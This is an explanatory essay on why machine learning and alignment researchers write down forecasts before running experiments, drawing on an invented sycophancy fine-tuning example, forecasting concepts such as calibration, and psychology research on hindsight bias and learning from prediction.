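# Predicting the results of experiments before running them, as practice for researchers

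## What the exercise is and how one round of it works

Machine learning researchers run many small experiments, often without being sure how they will turn out. Some researchers, particularly in AI alignment (the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend), write down what they expect before they run an experiment and then check the result against their prediction. They do this as practice, hoping that scoring many forecasts of their own experiments will make them better at judging which experiments to run and how much to conclude from the results.

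Researchers call that wider judgment "research taste", but they differ on how much it includes. Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, describes it as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, also include designing experiments and interpreting their results. *rTaste* (2026), a study of AI research agents, emphasizes judging, before anyone knows the outcome, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, and says researchers often do this through small experiments. The breadth of the definition matters because practice at predicting results bears most directly on design and interpretation, and only indirectly on the choice of problems.

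### The five steps

One round of the exercise has five steps: specify the experiment, write the prediction, run the experiment, score the prediction and review it. The following example is invented.

A team has a chat model that is sycophantic: it too readily agrees when a user says something false. The team has 500 test prompts, each containing a false claim, and the model currently agrees with the claim in 40% of them. The team plans to fine-tune (train further) a separate copy of the model on each of three candidate data mixes (sets of training examples), A, B and C, and then count the agreements again. *Specifying* the experiment means deciding everything that could affect that count, including the model, the prompts, the length of training, and who or what judges whether an answer agrees with the claim. A researcher who predicts the result before the team has decided these things may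 be predicting a different experiment from the one the team runs.

The researcher then writes a *prediction*, a statement about the result that is made before seeing it and can turn out right or wrong. For mix A, the researcher assigns a probability, called a credence, of 75% to the statement that the rate will be below 30%. The researcher's median is 25%, meaning the rate seems equally likely to be above or below 25%. The 80% interval is 15% to 35%, which leaves a 10% chance of a rate below 15% and a 10% chance of one above 35%. These numbers must be consistent because they describe the same beliefs. For example, a researcher with a median of 25% cannot give only 45% to a rate below 30%. The researcher also expects A to give the lowest rate, followed by B and then C.

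Each prediction also needs a resolution rule, which is a written definition of the results that would make it true, false or void. Here "below 30%" means agreement on fewer than 150 of the 500 prompts, and a crashed training run might void the prediction.

The team then *runs* the experiment as specified and records what it finds.

| Data mix | What the researcher predicted | Rate of agreement with false claims |
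|---|---|---|
| None (untreated model) | | 40% |
| A | 75% credence in a rate below 30%; median 25%; 80% interval 15% to 35%; lowest of the three | 31% |
| B | Second lowest | 27% |
| C | Highest of the three | 36% |

*Scoring* means calculating how well the prediction matched the result, using a formula the researcher chose in advance. *Reviewing* means asking why the prediction did well or badly. The researcher may have been wrong about what the data would teach the model or overlooked something the team already knew, or the score may be due to chance. The researcher then writes down what to expect differently next time.

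Real rounds are messier. In early 2023 a team led by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, studied a neural network that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and the team wanted to know what the network would do with cheese elsewhere, and how it worked inside. *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* describes how the members each recorded predictions throughout the project, to guard against hindsight bias (overestimating, once an outcome is known, how foreseeable it was) and to notice what they could predict and what surprised them.

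The team also published its questions before its findings and invited readers to fill in credences. One question asked whether a simple classifier, reading the network's activity about halfway through, could recover the position of the cheese with more than 70% accuracy. One reader gave this a 70% chance. Another gave it 60%, after subtracting ten points for the chance that the team would make a mistake with the classifier, which was sensible because bugs affect results too. Neither reader would put a number on the statement that the team would conclude that retraining the network was "more promising" than editing it. That statement had no usable resolution rule, since its truth depended on what the team decided to conclude.

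### Size, noise and skill

A credence that mix A will help doesn't specify the effect size, which is how much a change to an experiment alters the measured outcome, in stated units. In the invented example, mix A lowered the rate of agreement by 9 percentage points, mix B by 13 and mix C by 4. Forecasts need clear units, because "a 20% drop" from 40% could mean a drop to 20% or to 32%.

An effect also has to stand out from run-to-run noise, the spread of results when a team repeats the same experiment with different random seeds. (A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples.) If three repeats of the same experiment give accuracies of 81%, 83% and 84%, a new method that reaches 85% in a single run may be ahead only by luck. The four-point difference between mixes A and B could also be luck if the team trained on each mix only once.

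TasteVal is a test in which human experts and language models direct machine-learning experiments on a fixed budget. Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed transcripts and found that experts in the strongest human runs began by measuring how much results varied between repeats of an experiment, and later dismissed any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Noise also limits how well anyone can forecast. To estimate that limit, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds, then used the variation to calculate the error a forecaster would still make even if they knew the true average result.

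The baseline forecast, at the other end of the scale, is a simple prediction that needs no insight. For the sycophancy experiment, it can be "no change", or 40% for every mix. Jaffe and Sherburn used two baselines when they tested how well language models forecast the next score in a series of experiments. One was that the next score would equal the last one, and the other was that it would equal the best so far. A researcher whose forecasts are no more accurate than such baselines has shown no skill, even if the forecasts are close to the results.

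Two further terms describe a forecaster's record over many predictions. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a researcher gives 70% to each of twenty statements and about fourteen come true, they are well calibrated at that level. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. Suppose half of a team's ideas work. Someone who gives every idea 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the team choose between them. A colleague who gives 90% to every idea that works and 60% to every idea that fails discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, since none of the 60% ideas work.

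People can become better calibrated without becoming more accurate. *16 types of useful predictions*, a post on forecasting practice, distinguishes between learning that you are right 70% of the time when you thought it was 90%, and improving until you are right 90% of the time. The first improves calibration but doesn't make a researcher better at picking experiments. The number of rounds matters a great deal because a single round can't measure either calibration or accuracy.

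### Why researchers want the practice

Small experiments let a researcher complete rounds quickly. Ethan Perez, who runs alignment experiments on language models, advises in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) that frequent experiments should take no more than about 16 hours. The researcher can then start one in the evening, check the result in the morning and have a follow-up ready by night. To keep runs short, he suggests cutting test sets to 1,000 examples or even 300. A researcher who predicted and ran one experiment each working night would collect about twenty scored predictions a month. Perez also says that the ability to predict which ideas will work is one of the things that let a strong researcher succeed where others could not.

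Feedback on research directions comes far more slowly. Olah, known for his work on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that properly testing a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on taste each year. He suggests collecting much more feedback of lower quality. In one of his exercises, researchers notice when other people try ideas they have also had, and compare the results with what they expected. Someone who brainstorms seriously will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so other people's work can test many of the rest.

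Tests based on published papers have a weakness that one's own experiments lack. TurnTrout notes that readers are seldom surprised when a paper's method works, because researchers are less likely to share null results. He therefore promised to publish his team's findings however they turned out. Olah's exercise also doesn't include writing down the expectation, so the comparison relies on memory.

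In *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) compares learning research taste to training a neural network on scarce data. A researcher can look for more data or learn more from each piece, and explicit predictions help with the second. Nanda, who like Olah studies the inner workings of neural networks, recommends writing down a prediction and the reasons an idea looks good, pursuing the idea, and then asking whether the outcome came from luck, execution or judgment. He also recommends that junior researchers predict a mentor's answer and reasoning before asking which of two experiments to run, then look closely at any difference. He expects some skills to grow faster than others, because designing an experiment or reading a plot brings feedback within minutes or days, while choosing a problem may bring none for months or years. He therefore tells beginners to concentrate on the skills that bring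 fast feedback.

Nanda also believes that improving one part of taste often helps the others. This is the more doubtful part of his case, and it is not known whether skill at forecasting small experiments carries over to choosing research directions. Both men write from experience and give no measurements. Olah calls his piece a rough note and says he is hardly an expert. There appears to be no published trial of the whole exercise on working researchers, so their advice is best read as a plausible account of why it might help.

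More immediately, accurate forecasts could also save time and computing power. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that many of the ideas AI agents propose do not improve the score, so much of the time and computing power goes into experiments that are later discarded. Jaffe and Sherburn argue that a researcher who can already predict an experiment's outcome need not run it, and can use those resources for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain.

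They also saw the habit of predicting appear in an AI agent. When they made Opus 5.0, a language model from Anthropic, keep generating text while its experiments ran, it commonly wrote numeric predictions and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. The altered agent was 1.38 times as efficient with computing time as the ordinary one, but the 95% interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no gain. The altered agent also searched the literature more widely, so any gain may not have come from the predictions. The result is therefore weak evidence that predicting helped the agent, and even weaker evidence that it would help people.

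### Preregistration and other related practices

AI developers could use a similar procedure to test their understanding of a model. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes that a developer see the results of some tests of a model, predict the results of others without running them, and have a judge grade the predictions. On yes-or-no questions, the baseline is chance, about 50% right. Chan wants to find out whether the developer knows how the model will behave in new conditions, and any improvement in the developer's judgment would be a by-product. He is unsure the procedure is worth the trouble, since a developer could run more tests instead.

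Preregistration is much better established than the exercise, and people easily confuse the two because both involve writing something down before the results arrive. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) define it as committing to the steps of an analysis without knowing the outcomes. A researcher who chooses the analysis after seeing the data can nearly always find one that looks favourable. Their example is a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five health outcomes, and afterwards decides that the one that improved was the relevant one. A public, dated plan lets readers see which tests the researcher chose beforehand.

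Such a plan does not have to include a forecast. APS Observer's *Research Preregistration 101* tells psychologists that they can plan tests without predicting a specific outcome. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists the key features as writing a design and analysis plan in advance, posting it before seeing the outcomes, and reporting every planned analysis. The list does not include probabilities or effect sizes. A researcher may add them, and *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* argues that a preregistered claim makes a stronger test when it is specific, for instance by giving a range for the effect size.

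In the sycophancy example, a preregistration could list the 500 prompts, the three data mixes and the comparisons between them without including predicted rates. A researcher who expected mix A to lower the rate to 25% and a colleague who expected 38% could both sign it, and neither would have a recorded prediction to score afterwards.

Machine-learning researchers have also tried preregistration for its usual purpose of guarding against biased results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) reports interviews with practising researchers who used a preregistration template on an example task. Without the template, several of them might have produced biased estimates of how well their models would perform on new data. To train their judgment as well, researchers would also need to predict the estimate as a number beforehand.

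## Why the prediction must be written before the result is known

Learning a result changes what people think they expected, so a researcher who doesn't write down a prediction beforehand may misremember it. This error is called hindsight bias, and TurnTrout's team wanted to guard against it in the maze project. The evidence for it goes back to experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran with students in Israel in the early 1970s.

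### Readers who know the ending

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), the reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on a historical event or a clinical case. One passage was about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas were few but fought well in their own mountains, and the British officers became cautious only after several defeats.

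The passage had four possible outcomes. One group of students read it without an ending. Each of the other four groups read it with an added sentence saying that a different outcome had happened, so three of these groups read a false ending. All five groups then estimated how probable each outcome had been "in the light of the information appearing in the passage". Each group had about twenty English-speaking students, and the average estimates were as follows.

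| Outcome | Probability from readers with no ending | Probability from readers who had read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment using four events, which gave him 24 such comparisons. The probability rose in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The smallest rise was 3.6 points and the largest was the 23.4 points for the British victory. Only 2.1% of readers who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%. The typical distortion is therefore a moderate shift that a person could easily miss.

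The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Readers rated the relevance of the officers' late caution on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.28 among readers given no ending, 5.78 among those who believed the British had won, and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, when a team looks back at a failed training run, a detail of the data that nobody had thought about beforehand can look decisive.

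In the second experiment, Fischhoff told every student an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 percentage points more likely than did readers who really didn't know the ending. The gap in the first experiment was 10.8 points, and the difference between the two could be chance. In the third, students guessed how other students who did not know the ending had answered, and overestimated the probability those students gave the reported outcome by 8.7 points. A supervisor who knows that an experiment failed is likely to make a similar mistake and overestimate how clearly the person who ran it could have seen the failure coming.

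### Forecasts that people misremember

None of those students had made a forecast before learning the ending, so Fischhoff could only compare one group with another. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) compared people's memories with their own earlier answers. Before President Nixon visited China and then the Soviet Union in 1972, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Nobody told them that their memory would be tested. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers asked the same students to recall their original probabilities or, if they had forgotten one, to give the number they would have given at the time. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

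For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, although that difference is only borderline significant. For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could be chance. According to the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, students remembered a 50% forecast as roughly 70% if they thought the event had happened, and as roughly 40% if they thought it had not.

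Errors like these keep people from noticing when a result should have surprised them. As far as the students knew, 10% of the events to which they had given no chance happened, as did 16% of those to which they had given a 5% chance. A student checking the original forecasts would have learned to be less sure that unlikely things won't happen. But hardly any of the events that the students remembered rating as unlikely had happened, so a student relying on memory would have had little to learn.

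Fischhoff and Beyth also give an example of how misremembering a prediction can mislead someone about what to do next. Suppose a person gave an event a 30% chance, it happened, and they now remember having said 50%. They may decide to prepare better for events with even odds, which leaves them unprepared for the next 30% event. If they had remembered the 30%, they might have concluded that they had too little information to rule much out and should expect more surprises.

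Making a forecast did not seem to protect the students' memories. Another 64 students, who had made no forecast, tried to reconstruct the probabilities they would have given before the trips. About two thirds of them guessed too high for events they thought had happened, close to the figure for students who had made real forecasts. This suggests that forming an expectation, or even stating it aloud in a meeting, is not enough to remember it accurately. The researcher has to keep a record of the number and look at it again when the result arrives.

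### Findings that seem obvious

Many scientists have heard someone learn the result of a study, call it highly predictable, and conclude that nobody needed to run it. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) started from this complaint in the experiment closest to research practice. They had people read descriptions of experiments. Some learned what the first trial had shown, while others considered the possible results without knowing which had occurred. Both groups then judged how likely further trials were to give the same result, and those who knew the first result were more confident that it would recur.

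This form of the bias affects judgments about future results rather than past ones, and it could be harmful in machine learning. In the invented sycophancy experiment, a researcher who has seen mix B beat mix A once may feel that the result was inevitable and see little reason to repeat the training with new seeds.

People can also find a result obvious when it is false. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld made this point in 1949, in a review of the US Army's studies of its soldiers in the Second World War. He listed several supposed findings that readers could easily explain, then revealed that the studies had found the opposite in every case. He wrote, for example, that better-educated men showed more neurotic symptoms than less educated men, and that soldiers from the American South coped better with the heat of the Pacific islands than soldiers from the North.

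Cullen Murphy, editor of *The Atlantic*, once complained that social scientists discover day after day that people behave much as you would expect. *Hindsight Devalues Science*, an essay on Read the Sequences adapted from a psychology textbook, attributes that sense of having expected the result entirely to hindsight. Lazarsfeld's list gives this only partial support, because he was making an argument and did not measure anyone's reaction. Wong (1995) did measure reactions, and found that people tended to rate a finding from research on teaching as obvious whether they had read the real version or its reverse.

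Feeling that a result was obvious is therefore poor evidence that anyone could have predicted it. Researchers who hear that mix B beat mix A and find this natural can ask whether the opposite result would have seemed just as natural, but this is hard to answer honestly once they know the result. For this reason, some social scientists and at least one team of alignment researchers have collected other people's forecasts before releasing their results.

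### How large and how reliable the effect is

Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found that knowing the outcome moved people's answers by an average of 0.39 standard deviations. Researchers would normally call that a small to medium effect.

Effect sizes have varied a lot between individual replications. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the classic experiments. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, gives the replication's effect for Fischhoff's second experiment as 0.60, with 890 participants. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives 0.40 for the first experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff, with 608 participants.

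FORRT also lists two failures to replicate Fischhoff. In a preregistered study, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated his second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. An exploratory analysis combining all their comparisons gave an effect of 0.12. Pinto (2024) also added measures of depressive symptoms to Fischhoff's experiment and reports a null result in almost the same words. The two may describe the same data, so counting them as independent failures would be risky.

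These replications leave real doubt about how strongly an ending affects readers of a short passage about strangers. None of them repeated the Nixon study, so they do not test its result directly. That study is more relevant here because its participants tried to recall their own forecasts, as a researcher who relies on memory must do.

### Whether the change is only learning

Raising a probability after seeing an outcome can be sensible. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws four balls, replacing each one, and gets two of each colour, so the chance that the next ball is blue seems to be 50%. The fifth ball is blue, and because it is evidence about what the urn contains, the chance of blue on any draw should now seem higher. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, the new chance is four in seven, or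 about 57%.

The same applies to experiments. In the sycophancy example, the researcher gave a 75% probability that the rate for mix A would be below 30%, and it came out at 31%. If the team now plans to train on a similar mix, the researcher should give less than 75% to the same prediction for that mix. But if someone asks what the researcher believed before the first run, the answer is still 75%. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes knowledge of an outcome as useful for current decisions and future plans, but a source of error when people judge what someone should have known earlier.

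Fischhoff accepts that the objection has some force against his first experiment. Readers who learned that the Gurkhas had won might have legitimately learned something about colonial wars, and he could not calculate the correct probability of a unique event. The objection is weaker against the second and third experiments, because he asked what people would have said, or did say, *without* knowing the outcome.

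Even a reconstruction of that kind can be partly reasonable, because the outcome is evidence about what the forgotten forecast was. Suppose a well-calibrated researcher gives half of their statements a 30% chance of being true and the other half a 70% chance. Of the statements that come true, seven in ten will be ones that got 70%. If the researcher knows only that a statement came true, the best estimate of the forgotten forecast is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%, which is 58%.

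That estimate is right on average, but it nearly doubles every forecast of 30%, and those are the cases where the result was a surprise. A researcher could therefore reconstruct their forecasts rationally and still overlook the misses they could have learned the most from. This argument for writing predictions down assumes only that people forget, so it would hold even if hindsight bias were weaker than most psychologists think.

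### What a written record corrects

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components. *Memory distortion* is misremembering an earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). *Inevitability* is the belief that things could not have turned out otherwise ("It had to happen"). *Foreseeability* is the belief that one could have predicted the outcome ("I knew it would happen"). They think the components have partly different causes but call the evidence for separating them sparse.

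A written forecast corrects memory distortion, at least for the numbers in it. A researcher who rereads it and finds 75% can't go on believing they said 50%. It doesn't help with questions nobody wrote down, and it preserves the reasons behind the numbers only if the researcher recorded those too. Fischhoff's relevance ratings suggest the reasons are worth recording, since people's views of which facts mattered changed along with their probabilities.

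Even with a perfect record of the prediction, the result can seem inevitable afterward. The researcher can read the 75%, accept that it was their honest view, and still decide that mix A was bound to disappoint. Roese and Vohs trace this component of hindsight bias mainly to explanation. The better people can explain how an outcome came about, the more inevitable it seems. Surprising outcomes can even produce *more* hindsight bias if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. After a training run there are usually many candidate explanations, including the data, the length of training and the way the team graded the answers.

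A written prediction only partly corrects the sense that a result was foreseeable. Someone who recorded a 75% credence in the opposite result will find it hard to claim "I knew it" about mix A, but they can still say that the number never reflected their real hunch. Pride also affects how foreseeable a result seems, and Roese and Vohs suggest that its effect depends on a person's role. People who had control over a failure tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders protect their self-esteem by saying they knew it would happen. If this holds in a laboratory, the person who ran a failed experiment will find the failure less foreseeable than the colleagues who watched, and each of them can check their claim against what they wrote beforehand.

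Evidence from working researchers is scarce and gives little support to the usual claims. Nosek and colleagues gave hindsight bias as one reason to preregister studies. *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (Blank, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) tested this reasoning with 351 people presenting posters at conferences. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that the study found no relationship between whether presenters had preregistered and how expected they said their results were, with a correlation of −0.01. Blank and colleagues had not expected this, and they now suspect that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

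Their study suggests that committing to a plan of analysis will not by itself change how predictable a result feels, but it doesn't settle the matter for written forecasts. Many presenters may have preregistered without a forecast and so had no number to compare with the outcome. The presenters also rated how expected a result seemed afterwards, which is closer to foreseeability than to memory, and nobody checked those ratings against earlier forecasts. People who preregister may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

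It is also uncertain how much hindsight bias harms later decisions. Roese and Vohs argue that it makes people overconfident. They cite a horse-race betting experiment in which inducing hindsight bias made participants more confident about similar bets and more willing to make them. But Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, says he knows of no empirical evidence that hindsight bias raises confidence in later judgments. Researchers who don't record their predictions may well become overconfident, but psychologists disagree about whether this has been shown.

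### Considering how the opposite could have happened

Because a record does little to reduce the feeling that a result was inevitable, researchers need another way to deal with that feeling. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might work. Expertise is not a dependable defence either. Roese and Vohs report that a 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less hindsight bias, but that Guilbault and colleagues found no relation when they used more studies and a stricter definition of expertise.

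The remedy that Roese and Vohs consider consistently effective is to explain how a different outcome could have happened. In one experiment they describe, physicians read about a patient's symptoms and then learned which of several diagnoses had proved correct. Some of them also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true. Those physicians showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some. Before settling on an explanation for the sycophancy result, a researcher can likewise write down a reason why mix A might have given the lowest rate.

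Considering too many alternative outcomes can increase hindsight bias. When people have to think of ten ways in which things could have gone differently, they find it hard, and they take the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was likely. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives.

Imagining some alternatives can make the actual result seem more inevitable. If an athlete loses and a spectator thinks "if she had trained harder, she would have won", the thought can have this effect because it supplies a neat cause for the defeat. "If we had trained for longer, mix A would have won" may do the same for a research team. It is probably safer to ask how the same experiment might have come out differently if only the random seed changed.

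## Whether predicting first makes people learn more from the result

Making a prediction leaves a record, and it may also change how much a researcher learns from the result. Physics teachers and psychologists who study memory have tested this idea on students and schoolchildren.

### Physics demonstrations

In *Classroom Demonstrations* (2004), Crouch, Fagen and colleagues studied 133 premedical students taking introductory physics at Harvard. The students' weekly classes covered seven demonstrations over a semester. In one, an instructor threw a rubber ball and a putty ball at a bowling pin to see which would knock it over.

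Each week, some classes saw no demonstration, some watched it and heard an explanation, and some recorded a prediction before watching and hearing the explanation. The rest recorded a prediction, watched, and discussed the result with classmates before hearing the explanation. The classes switched conditions from week to week, so every student experienced each one about equally often. At the end of the semester, 122 students completed a test that described the same seven situations and asked what would happen and why.

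| What students did | Correct outcome on the later test | Correct explanation on the later test | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw no demonstration | 61% | 22% | 0 minutes |
| Watched | 70% | 24% | 11 minutes |
| Predicted, then watched | 77% | 30% | 13 minutes |
| Predicted, watched and discussed | 82% | 32% | 21 minutes |

Watching a demonstration without predicting its result hardly improved students' explanations. Students who also predicted scored 7 percentage points higher on outcomes and 6 points higher on explanations than those who only watched, and predicting took two extra minutes. Crouch and colleagues conclude that predicting improves understanding, but their statistical tests compared each group only with students who saw no demonstration. A simple calculation from their published figures suggests that, if predicting made no difference, gaps this large between predicting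 and watching would still occur by chance roughly 10% of the time for outcomes and nearly 20% for explanations. The study is therefore stronger evidence against passive watching than for prediction.

The students did not need to predict correctly to benefit. Those who predicted without discussion were right only 26% of the time. The discussion group was right 41% of the time and spent eight more minutes on each demonstration, but did only slightly better in the end.

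People who predict first may learn more because they watch more carefully. When physics students at two large universities reported what they saw in demonstrations, about one report in five contradicted what happened. Students who predicted first were roughly 20% more likely to observe the outcome correctly, whether or not their prediction was right. Students who misread the outcome did not learn the concept from the demonstration.

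### Predicting before or after seeing the answer

Someone who predicts an answer also spends time thinking about the question, and that thinking might be what helps. Garvin Brod, a psychologist in Frankfurt, has tried to separate the two. In *When generating a prediction boosts learning*, Brod, Hasselhorn and Bunge had 36 university students learn under two conditions. In one, the students predicted an answer before seeing it. In the other, they saw the answer and then said what they would have predicted, which Brod calls postdiction. The students had to use what they already knew in both conditions, and only the order differed.

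In a geography task, students ranked twelve European countries by population, studied pairs of them with the true figures, and ranked them again. They did this with a separate list of countries for each condition. Their average error fell from 2.33 places to 0.90 with prediction, and from 2.12 to 1.11 with postdiction. The difference in improvement was about half a standard deviation, normally considered a medium effect. But half of that difference arose because students' initial rankings were less accurate in the prediction condition. By the end, students were only 0.21 places more accurate on the countries they had made predictions about.

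In a second task, the same students tried to remember the results of real German football matches. Predicting improved their memory only for results that clearly contradicted what they expected, and did not improve it overall.

Brod, Greve and colleagues (2022), in *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information*, had 23 schoolchildren aged 10 to 14 learn numerical facts, such as how many out of ten animal species are insects. Again, predicting gave no significant overall gain. But after predicting, the children best remembered answers that were very close to their prediction or very far from it. With postdiction, their memory got steadily worse as the answers became more unexpected.

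Hindsight bias makes this comparison harder to interpret. The children's predictions were off by an average of 2.36 points on a ten-point scale, while the expectations they reported after seeing the answer were off by only 1.63. An answer that still seemed far off in hindsight may have been unusually strange, so the "unexpected" answers in the two conditions were probably not alike.

If the same pattern holds for researchers, they will remember a large miss but may soon forget a moderate one, such as the 31% for mix A in the sycophancy example, compared with a median of 25%.

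### Why predicting might help

The simplest explanation for why predicting helps is that it brings prior knowledge to mind, which gives the new fact something to connect to. *Predicting as a learning strategy* (Brod, 2021) reviews evidence for this from an experiment by Cyr and Anderson. English speakers predicted the meanings of Spanish words that look like English words but mean something else. Predicting improved their memory when the wrong guess was related to the right answer, as with *carrera*, which looks like "career" but means "degree". It did not help when the two were unrelated, as with *carpeta*, which looks like "carpet" but means "folder".

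Prior knowledge doesn't explain all of the benefit of predicting. Brod also describes experiments by Zawadzka and Hanczakowski, in which people saw a word with two meanings, such as "ball", and predicted a related word, sometimes with the wrong meaning in mind. On a later test with the same word, predicting had helped only those who had thought of the right meaning. But with a different hint, such as "dress", it had helped both groups equally. Connections formed while thinking about "ball" should not have helped people answer a different hint, so predicting may simply have made them pay more attention to the correct answer.

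Surprise could produce that extra attention. Pupils widen when people are surprised, so Brod and colleagues measured students' pupils during the geography task. After a prediction, they widened more for unexpected answers than for expected ones. There was no such difference with postdiction. Students whose pupils reacted more strongly after predicting also tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.34. The correlation doesn't show that surprise caused the learning, since students who cared more about the task might have both reacted more and learned more.

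The later experiments give this explanation mixed support. Brod and colleagues found no link between pupil size and memory in the schoolchildren, but they suspect that experiment had too few questions to detect one. In an experiment with 28 university students, they did find a link, but only for answers very far from the prediction. That experiment had no postdiction condition, so it can't show that predicting created the link.

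Evidence also suggests that adults can get the benefit without predicting. In *Cognitive Prerequisites for Generative Learning* (Breitwieser and Brod, 2021), 25 children and 25 university students either predicted a fact or made up an example of it before seeing the answer. The children remembered more after predicting, but the two methods worked about equally well for the students. An experiment this small could have missed a modest difference, but it raises the possibility that researchers would learn as much from some other exercise that made them think about the question first.

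Curiosity is a third possible mechanism, but the evidence for it is weaker. In another experiment Brod reviews, people became more curious about a fact when they predicted it than when they gave an example. They remembered facts better when they were more curious about them, but predicting did not improve their memory overall. Their pupils widened with curiosity while they waited for the answer, but not when it appeared. Even if curiosity adds little to memory, it may help people keep up the habit of predicting. The university students in both the geography and football tasks found predicting much more fun than postdiction.

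### Errors made with confidence

In a 2001 study, Butterfield and Metcalfe asked people trivia questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, and then showed them the correct one. On a retest five minutes later, people were more likely to correct mistakes they had made with high confidence than those they had made with low confidence. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect.

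The usual explanation is again surprise. Brod reports that Fazio and Marsh found that after confident errors, people also remembered irrelevant details better, such as the colour of the text the answer appeared in. This suggests that they were paying closer attention. Another possible explanation is that people are more confident about subjects they know well, and that this knowledge makes the correct answer easier to remember.

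These experiments show that confidence affects learning, but they do not show that stating an answer beforehand does. Everyone in them answered first, so there was no comparison with people who held a confident belief without stating it and then learned that it was wrong. The experiments give researchers another reason to record credences, because they can then distinguish a miss at 90% from a miss at 55%. Inflating a credence to make the result more surprising would be a mistake, since it would make the researcher's calibration worse.

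### When predicting fails to help

Someone who knows nothing about a question can only guess. Brod distinguishes guessing from predicting because people have little confidence in a guess, so they have little reason to be surprised when it is wrong. Guessing can still help people remember the answer, even when nearly every guess is wrong, but the benefit seems to come from searching memory rather than from surprise. A new researcher who assigns a 50% chance to every outcome may therefore learn less from each result than a colleague who has real expectations.

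The delay between the prediction and the result may matter too. Brod reports that guessing helps only if the correct answer follows shortly afterwards, although people have also benefited from answering questions before reading a text that contains the answers. In his own experiments the answer came within seconds. None of these experiments tested a delay as long as a training run, which may take all night. Rereading the prediction just before opening the results would take little time and might offset the delay.

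Surprise alone isn't enough to make children learn from a result. In *Being proven wrong elicits learning in children*, Brod, Breitwieser and colleagues found that children's pupils reacted when their predictions failed, but stronger reactions were not associated with better revision of their beliefs. In a second experiment, only children with better inhibitory control (holding back a first response) learned from outcomes they had predicted wrongly. Adults generally have more of this control, but a researcher attached to a hypothesis may have a similar problem.

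For researchers, the most useful example of predicting first failing to help comes from physics verification labs, where students use equipment themselves to confirm physics they have already met in lectures. The students predict, observe and explain, much as they would in a demonstration, but *Seeing the real world* (Smith and Holmes, 2017) cites research that found no measurable gain in students' knowledge of physics from such labs.

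Smith and Holmes suggest several reasons. Students in these labs usually calculate the expected result from a textbook equation, so they may never test their own ideas. They also have to manage the equipment, the variability of the data, a worksheet and their teammates, which leaves less attention for the physics. In a demonstration, the instructor handles most of this. Smith and Holmes base their argument on earlier studies and ask other researchers to test it. If they are right, a machine learning researcher who copies the expected accuracy from a published paper probably won't learn much from seeing it confirmed.

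### How far this applies to researchers

None of these experiments tested working researchers, clinicians or engineers. Most also measured how well people remembered facts, which researchers rarely need to do. Someone who forgets that mix A gave a rate of 31% can look it up. They need to learn why the rate was 31% and what that implies for the next data mix. The closest evidence comes from the explanations students gave in the Harvard test, and even those who had predicted gave fully correct ones only 30% of the time. Brod limits his review to simple facts and leaves open whether predicting from a complex theory works the same way.

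Researchers can form their own expectations, as students did in the demonstrations. But they also have to deal with code, equipment and variable data, as students did in the labs, where predicting did not seem to help.

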